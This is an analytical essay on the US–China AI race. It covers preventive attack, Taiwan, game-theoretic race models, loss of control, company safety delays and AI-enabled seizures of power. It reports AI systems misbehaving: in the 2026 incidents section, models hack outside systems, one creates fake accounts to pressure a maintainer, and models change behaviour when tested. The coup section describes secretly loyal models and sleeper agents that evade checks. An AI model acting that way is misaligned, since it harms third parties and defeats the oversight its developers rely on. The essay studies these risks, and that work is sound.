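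### Syria in 2007 and China in 1964

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria had been building in secret with North Korean help. Israeli leaders feared it would produce plutonium for bombs. Much of the suspected programme depended on that one building, and Syria had no nuclear weapons to respond with. President Assad did not retaliate, and Israel made that easier for him by keeping quiet about the attack.

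The United States held back in a harder case. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb. President Kennedy had an envoy raise the subject with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in helping. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. A State Department study had argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the drawbacks and risks of attacking. American intelligence was also poor. Analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so bombing a suspected plutonium reactor might have achieved little.

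An attack on American or Chinese AI would look more like the 1964 case. There are many targets, and an attacker would struggle to identify the most important ones. The main difference from 1964 is how much leaders think the technology matters. Johnson's advisers could tolerate a Chinese bomb, but might have chosen differently if they had expected it to give China control over the United States.

### Why nuclear powers may hold back

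The United States and China can now also destroy each other's cities. Mueller points out that American AI is spread across many companies and sites, so crippling it with physical attacks would take a large operation that China could not hide. Small-scale sabotage would be easier to deny but probably achieve less. He also notes that wars between states have been rare in the past 80 years, despite plenty of hostility.

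The exception that worries him is desperation. Japan launched a disastrous war in 1941 because its leaders thought the alternative was worse, and Chinese leaders might feel the same if they were about to lose the race for good. The country in front could also attack to stop its rival from catching up. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider whether a state might fight to gain the advantages of AGI or to deny them to another state.

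### Taiwan

China could disrupt American AI through Taiwan without striking the United States. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* calls America's reliance on the island for AI chips "a glaring vulnerability". China already claims Taiwan and keeps large forces nearby. If it imposed a blockade, Washington might not know whether Beijing wanted Taiwan, an end to the American AI project, or both. Rendall and colleagues expect that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to become a war.

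A blockade would have to begin early to stop an AI project, because American developers could keep using the chips they already had. If American compute doubled every six months, a blockade that began three months before completion would leave the project with about 70% of its planned compute, while one that began two years before completion would leave it with about 6%. China would therefore have to act when it knew least about whether the project would succeed.

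AI could also affect the fighting itself. Fearon warns that better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion of Taiwan. But he guesses that AI will generally favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. That would help Taiwan, since invaders would have to cross about 130 kilometres of sea at the narrowest point.

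New chip factories outside Taiwan would make a blockade of the island less useful against American AI. They might also make China less worried about destroying TSMC and reduce America's economic reason to defend Taiwan. The United States could limit this last effect by keeping its military commitments steady while production moved.

### Which options carry the greatest danger of war

The ratings below show how much each option would probably add to the danger of war. They depend on whether a decisive advantage is possible and on what leaders believe about it.

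| Option | Impossible, and leaders know it | Impossible, but leaders think it is possible | Possible, and leaders know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack China's AI programme | High | Very high | Very high |
| Race to superintelligence | Low | High | High |
| Threaten sabotage | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Deny China chips | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Agree on verified limits | Low | Low | Low while the agreement holds, very high if it collapses |

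Attacking China's programme is the most dangerous choice in every column because it starts the fighting. Racing is mainly a waste of money if everyone knows it can't bring dominance. It becomes dangerous when leaders believe it can, even if they are wrong. Pimpale expects countries that fear for their deterrents to build more weapons and to rely more on launching as soon as they detect an attack, which leaves less time to notice a false alarm.

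In the last column, threatening sabotage could be safer than an unrestrained race if both countries understood the red lines and stopped before crossing them. In the middle column, the threat could provoke a crisis over a project that would never have given anyone control. Talks would reduce the danger in every column, but they would not solve the commitment problem.

A decisive advantage would look more plausible if the US Navy managed to follow every Chinese missile submarine for months, if interceptors reliably told warheads from decoys in realistic tests, or if AI-designed weapons began to reach the armed forces within months rather than years. So far, AI's large gains have been in software and research.

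If China dispersed its mobile missiles, put more of its forces on alert and lifted its limits on American chips soon after a major AI breakthrough, it would probably be taking the possibility of American dominance seriously. Growth in China's nuclear arsenal would be weaker evidence, because that expansion began before AI became central to the rivalry.

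## Whether a race makes loss of control more likely

The United States could win a race without provoking a war and still lose control of the AI it had built. Rendall and colleagues call this the third danger of a race, after being overtaken by a rival and starting a war. The first two come with any arms race, but loss of control is new because earlier weapons could not pursue goals of their own. It could also be the worst of the three because everyone would lose.

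A country that slows down is easier to overtake, which might seem to favour racing. Rendall and colleagues answer that at most one country can win, and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States. Their argument about loss of control depends on whether haste makes developers less careful and on how much care superintelligence needs, not on China's current intentions.

### How competition weakens safety work

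Developers train AI partly by rewarding results that score well. The score only approximates what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Training also rewards a system's behaviour without revealing the reasons for it, so a model that behaves well in training may behave differently in use. Testers need time to discover this, and their work has become harder because frontier models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

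A company that expects a competitor to release a stronger model next month has a reason to cut a three-month test short and to move staff and chips from safety to capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on controlling superintelligence, but never delivered it. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

Secrecy adds to the risk of losing control of AI. Developers that hide their research from rivals also find it harder to share safety methods, and outsiders know less about the dangers.

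Competition also gives the least cautious developer the most influence. If five companies independently judge whether a dangerous model is safe to deploy, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is, there is a 41% chance that at least one will deploy it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects could not afford a frontier model today, but it would take only one well-funded project to deploy a dangerous model.

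Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race also imply a greater risk of losing control of AI. A lead brings decisive military advantage only if AI improves too fast for rivals to keep up. At that speed, methods that control one generation of AI may fail on the next, and developers would have little time to replace them. A system able to defeat China's armed forces could also defeat those of the United States if it escaped control.

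### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models these pressures mathematically. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

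A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. To win, the second team must choose a safety level at least D below the leader's. Winning that way would be worth about s − D to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to undercut the leader as long as s is no higher than D/e. The leader therefore chooses

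s = D / e

or complete safety if D is larger than e.

| Lead (D) | How much teams mind losing (e) | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

A larger lead makes the race safer, which supports Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead to work on safety. Less hostility helps just as much, which supports the case for better relations with China. A policy can improve one factor and worsen the other. If export controls doubled the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled hostility from 0.5 to 1, the risk would stay at 60%.

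In the model, the leader takes every precaution its lead allows, because it gains nothing from a disaster. A real leader who doubted the danger might spend the lead on something else, and Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. The model also leaves out values of e above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials could come to think this way, as some people did when they said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War.

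Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. The table below applies their formulas to a case in which e is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2. In this case, abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as raising its capability by 1, which is half the full range.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
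|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, having more teams usually makes a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does knowing more about rivals' capabilities, because a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This is a problem for Kreps's argument that governments would be safer if they could follow each other's progress. But the model covers only information about capability. Evidence that a rival has stopped training dangerous AI systems could have the opposite effect, which the model cannot show because its teams act separately. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams that trusted each other more might agree to take more precautions than they would alone.

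These percentages show how the risk changes rather than how large it is. Nobody knows the real value of e or how much speed a developer gives up by being careful.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which each country prefers restraint as long as the other restrains itself too. The two games can differ only in the payoff a country gets from racing while the other restrains itself.

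| What happens | US payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | US payoff in a trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries restrain | 3 | 3 |
| The US races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both countries race | 1 | 1 |
| The US restrains alone | 0 | 0 |

China's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does best by racing alone, because it gains dominance. In the trust dilemma, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint because the winner might lose control of its AI or provoke a war.

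Let p be the probability that China shows restraint. American restraint is then worth 3p in either game. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always more than restraint is worth. In the trust dilemma, racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is better if p is above one half. For example, if the United States in the trust dilemma is 80% sure that China will show restraint, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 1.8. If it is only 30% sure, restraint is worth 0.9 and racing 1.3.

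A country needs less trust to choose restraint if mutual restraint is worth more. Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint a value of 10 and use the same values as here for the other payoffs in the trust dilemma. Restraint is then better if p is above one ninth.

In one example, mistrust leads the US to build superintelligence despite the risk. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of their own, they will build it. They would hold back only if they thought the chance of China building it was below 10%. Inspections that let the US verify Chinese restraint could therefore change the American decision without making the technology safer.

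*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely superintelligence has to be to cause disaster for the trust dilemma to apply. If disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, the probability must exceed 1 / (1 + k).

| How bad disaster is compared with how good winning is | Probability of disaster above which restraint can hold |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
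| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |

The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. A reader objected that an individual leader might race even at a fairly high risk, because winning might let them live almost indefinitely with superintelligence's help instead of dying of old age.

The type of game therefore depends on what leaders value and believe as well as on the technology. A president who dismisses the companies' concerns as a hoax, as Trump has, sees the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, even if his advisers think it is a trust dilemma. Persuading leaders that the danger is real could help bring about an agreement as much as better inspections would.

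### RAND's comparison of risk and reward

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, do not assume that either game is the right one. In their model for RAND, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, which covers dangers such as loss of control, misuse and war. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still has a chance, x, of being first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

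(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a cautious country has a 25% chance of beating an accelerating one. The expected gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × 80, or 20, before subtracting the harm that accelerating does to each country. If that harm is below 20, both countries accelerate. If it is above 20, mutual restraint becomes stable, because neither country gains by breaking it.

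Mutual acceleration is also stable in this model, however great the risk. One accelerating country exposes both to the full risk, so the other gains no safety by holding back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one. The added risk seems likely, since two rushed projects have more chances to fail than one. American caution would then reduce the risk somewhat even if China raced.

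Katzke and Futerman's argument also has a weakness under this formula. They say that a decisive advantage makes a race more dangerous, which raises c. But it also makes being first more valuable, which raises A − B. Their conclusion holds only if the danger grows more than the value of being first. They partly answer this by saying that an American victory might destroy American democracy and so be worth less than it appears.

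In a second version of RAND's model, the countries choose again in each round until one develops AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain while AGI seems far away. Suppose the temptation to accelerate exceeds the shared cost by 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint has to bring at least 1.1 more in ordinary benefits per round than accelerating alone would in order to last. If the chance is 50%, it has to bring at least 10 more. Governments that wait to negotiate until AGI looks imminent will therefore face a stronger temptation to cheat. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends RAND's work to risks that accumulate over time, and finds that these could make cooperation possible.

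### Incidents in 2026

AI systems exceeded their limits several times in 2026. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and many people grew far more alarmed as details emerged, according to *The Pacing of the Frontier*. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of the software project it was attacking. When the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model did not attack less often.

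Anthropic also disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

These incidents show that developers don't fully control today's agents. They are weaker evidence that racing is the cause, because there is no slower AI industry to compare with this one. All of them also happened during tests of hacking ability, when testers wanted the models to attack something. But more time and more safety staff could prevent mistakes in setting up a test. The same mistakes would matter much more with a system that could copy itself to other computers and resist being shut down.

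### Voluntary delays

Companies have sometimes held back despite the competition. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Cancelling the release kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public, but it does not by itself stop a company from using a model in its own research.

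Anthropic intervened earlier in the process, by delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, according to a reader's comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Competition would normally push companies to move researchers from safety to capabilities.

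The delay may gain very little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated that six weeks without pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments and work at other companies would continue during that time.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve future models. Amodei proposed that AI companies generally wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested such rules in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress.

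| Wait after training each new model | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 126 days |

The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to every new model, but it is still short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has said that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and neither rule adds nearly that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, and wants the driver to stop instead.

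Competition among American companies, as well as fear of China, keeps these delays short. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, but they are even closer to one another, so a company that waits alone is likely to be overtaken by an American rival first. Lifland doubts that even a joint American slowdown would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it probably requires an agreement with China.

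### If alignment is easier than feared

Amodei believes developers can build AI safely. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully they train, test and monitor their models, and rejects the idea that they are rolling "grim cosmic dice". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Amodei asserts this view more than he argues for it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, is much more worried. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

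Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe its supporters' argument that safety research needs frontier models. Researchers cannot be sure that what they learn from weak systems applies to strong ones, and strong systems could do much of the research themselves. The argument supports both optimism and speed, since it implies that slowing AI would slow safety work too.

Safety researchers' need for strong models is a good reason not to stop far below the frontier, but a weaker reason not to slow down at it. Racing gives researchers stronger models sooner but less time with each. If a company spends six months instead of two with its best model before training the next, its safety researchers get three times as long to study it and can use it as an assistant throughout.

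If alignment is easy, a race is less likely to end in loss of control. Alignment work would slow developers only slightly, so they would gain little by skipping it, and even a lead of a few months might be enough time to finish it. Developers would still have to do the work, though, and a company in a hurry may skip even a quick test.

Easy alignment would also make the race harder to avoid. In RAND's model, it reduces the harm to both countries from accelerating, which makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. It could also increase the danger of war, because China would have more reason to fear an American superintelligence that reliably followed orders. And if China could control its own superintelligence just as easily, Americans could no longer argue that they must win for the sake of safety, and would have to argue instead about who should hold the power.

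Nobody yet knows how hard alignment is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. If the United States slows down and alignment proves easy, it loses some months of benefits and part of its lead, but if it races and alignment proves hard, it may have no chance to correct the mistake. That favours slowing down whenever the lead is long enough to allow it.

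The United States can also share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to AI, since no country benefits if its rival loses control. Sharing would work best if alignment is fairly easy, because even a developer that refused to slow down might adopt a method that took almost no extra time.

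## Who would hold power after an American win

If the United States builds superintelligence first, avoids a war and keeps the system under human control, the system will do what its controllers want, so it matters a lot who they are. Katzke and Futerman point out that AI able to defeat China's armed forces would give the few people in charge of it a similar advantage over everyone else in America. The race could therefore end American democracy, even though it was meant to protect democracy from China.

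### How AI removes the checks on rulers

Aschenbrenner warned that a ruler with obedient robots would not need soldiers and police who might refuse orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from the research nonprofit Forethought, argues that leaders in established democracies could also do without such soldiers and police, and could replace officials and workers.

If a plot to seize power needs 100 officers, and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.6%. But 100 copies of one AI model would probably all behave the same way, so the plotter would need only one model to comply. This uniformity could also make AI a stronger check than soldiers, because every copy would refuse if developers had trained the model to refuse reliably.

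Forethought describes three ways in which AI could help someone seize power:

- **Open loyalty:** An institution's leaders get AI that puts their orders above the law.
- **Secret loyalty:** AI appears to serve its users but works for someone else, like a spy.
- **Exclusive access:** A few people keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design and political strategy to themselves.

All of these require AI far more capable than today's. Loyal AI is most dangerous once governments and armies depend on it, while exclusive access could be dangerous before then. A plotter would not need to automate a whole army, since some of the more than 200 coups that succeeded between 1950 and 2010 needed only a few battalions.

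### A president with a national project

A president already commands the armed forces, and a national project like the one Aschenbrenner proposes could add command of the most advanced AI. Forethought's scenarios suggest how a president might use it:

1. The president puts all frontier AI development under one agency, citing national security, and only a few senior officials can use the strongest systems.
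2. Federal agencies replace staff with AI that gives priority to the president's instructions. It helps the president's party win elections and finds laws to enforce selectively against opponents.
3. During a dispute with a foreign rival, the military rushes to buy robots that must obey both the law and the president, with no clear rule for when the two conflict.
4. The president claims emergency powers and dissolves Congress, and the robots enforce the order.

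Until the last step, the president could give an ordinary reason for each decision, such as efficiency or defence. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which are of little use to a president against domestic opponents.

Citizens could also lose economic influence. Governments that rely on oil revenue often become less accountable because they need little tax from their citizens, and Forethought expects a similar effect if governments come to rely on taxing AI companies.

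### A company's leadership

The chief executive of an AI company has no army, so to seize power he would have to subvert the government's or build his own. He could subvert the government's without telling anyone else. He could first replace his researchers with AI that obeys him, then order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass this loyalty on to the next, until the military bought weapons that ran on one of these models.

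If a leader tried to insert hidden goals into a major AI model today, staff would probably notice. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover. Inserting it would also take a lot of technical work, and staff would be much less of a safeguard once AI did most of it.

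A company far ahead of its rivals could build an army by constructing automated factories for ordinary robots and quickly switching them to making armed drones. This seems less likely than secret loyalty, because a government can see factories and would have time to ask what they could produce.

### One country over all the others

The United States could also dominate the world without a coup at home. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Americans might still elect their president, but about 96% of the world's people would have no vote. Anyone who then seized power in Washington might also gain control of the rest of the world.

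This requires a decisive advantage, which China's nuclear weapons make doubtful. Countries without nuclear weapons would be much easier to dominate, including American allies.

### How the options change the risk

A merged, secret project makes a seizure of power easier. Outsiders would know too little about its methods to check its models for secret loyalties, and the project's own checks might be unreliable because the AI doing the checking could share those loyalties. With no competitors, the project would have less reason to give others access to its best systems. The government and the army would also depend on a single supplier. Plan B would add a conflict with China, which would make secrecy and emergency powers easier to justify.

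On the other hand, a merged project's tighter security would help keep out foreign spies, who might make its AI loyal to them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that centralisation is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power, but calls this very uncertain.

Private competition leaves several centres of power, and a government can use one company's AI to monitor another's. But rising costs may reduce the number of frontier developers, and the first company to automate its research could pull far ahead. Export controls preserve competition among American companies, but they also lengthen the American lead, which makes it easier for the United States to dominate other countries. A coalition would reduce that danger if allies had real votes over how its members used AI.

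A treaty would delay the AI systems someone would need to seize power, but it could entrench the governments that sign it. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could lead a coalition that stopped developers in other countries for decades, and governments could use the monitoring of AI researchers against their critics. Washington and Beijing might also overlook each other's repression, because a new government in either country could abandon the deal. Even Barnett and Scher rate the risk of harmful lock-in at least as high under a halt as under private competition.

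Plan A tries to avoid this by spreading AI among many companies, with no single global regulator. Developers would also have to publish which values they train into their models, a disclosure Kokotajlo compares to the ingredients label on food. But the plan's inspectors would mainly check how China trained its AI, and might have no say in whether Chinese police used it against dissidents. The joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose could entrench the two governments more deeply, because it is meant to stay ahead of everyone else.

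Requiring both countries to renew a treaty every few years would make it harder for them to entrench themselves. It would also give each regular chances to leave.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over who decides how the military may use AI. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the terms for the Pentagon's use banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful uses". On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk" and bar it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary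 Judgment* (2026). Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology.

The Pentagon applied the label under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the 2–1 appeals ruling.

| Question | California district court, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
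|---|---|---|
| Which law did the Pentagon use? | A procurement law with a narrower definition of risk | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, because it shapes how Claude works, whatever its motives |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, because it could respond afterwards |
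| Result | The court set the label aside | The label stays |

The democratic argument for the government's side is that voters choose the president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. But Anthropic believed that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. If the law has gaps, "all lawful uses" could include many that Congress never considered.

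Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude existed only in the contract, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used the model. The appeals court was more concerned about updates, because Anthropic trains each new version and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A secret loyalty could enter a military system through such an update. This danger is not specific to Anthropic. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" models, and neither court found that the company had bad intentions.

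Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May the administration was defending its blacklisting of Anthropic in court while still looking for a way to use the company's Mythos model against cyber threats.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals ruling, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November.

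### Whether democracies can bind themselves

Supporters of a race can accept these dangers and still prefer an American win. The Chinese Communist Party already controls the army, the courts and the press, so a Chinese leader with superintelligence would face few checks, while an American president would have to overcome Congress, judges, state governments and elections. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance, provided the United States remains a liberal democracy.

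Suppose a Chinese win had a 95% chance of ending in lasting dictatorship and an American win had a 30% chance. The American win would be better, but its risk could still be higher than the risk under an agreement. Racing would probably raise the risk from an American win, because developers would work fast, in secret and without public input.

The United States has placed legal limits on its presidents before, with mixed success. In 1978 Congress required the government to get orders from a special court for foreign-intelligence wiretaps inside the country. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised some such wiretaps without court orders, and the public did not find out until 2005.

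Divided control would make a secret order harder to carry out. Several people would have to approve any change to a model, and no officer would command enough military AI to stage a coup. Forethought also suggests storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places so that inspectors could detect later tampering, though this would not reveal a loyalty inserted during training. If all the approvers worked for the president, he could replace those who refused, so some should answer to Congress or the courts.

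Oversight by Congress and the courts may be too slow. The California judgment came six months after Trump's order, and the length of task that AI can complete roughly triples in that time on METR's current trend. Judges may also be reluctant to intervene in a crisis. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the label, partly because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's AI purchases "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Legislators from both parties would need access to the most advanced systems before any crisis began.

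Developers can publish rules that tell their models to refuse illegal orders, and outsiders can test whether the models follow those rules. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests, as a minimum, that AI must not help undermine the constitutional order. In a constitutional crisis, though, both sides may claim to be defending that order. A model secretly loyal to a particular person or group could also pass the tests.

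Rules of this kind give some power to the people who write them. Axios reported in November 2026 that some Anthropic employees think humanity should in many cases hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, argued for keeping humans in charge. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. A model that refuses to fire on protesters limits a president's power, but if it set policy, much of that power could pass to the company that trained it.

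Forethought also wants the military to buy AI from several developers, so that one compromised company could not take over the whole force. This would do less to protect citizens from the government. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. Forethought had expected contract terms to be a strong safeguard, because a government cannot change them on its own. The dispute suggests this was too optimistic, since a government can punish a company that insists on its terms and buy from another. If Congress wrote the same limits into law, they would apply to every supplier, so a president could not avoid them by switching companies.
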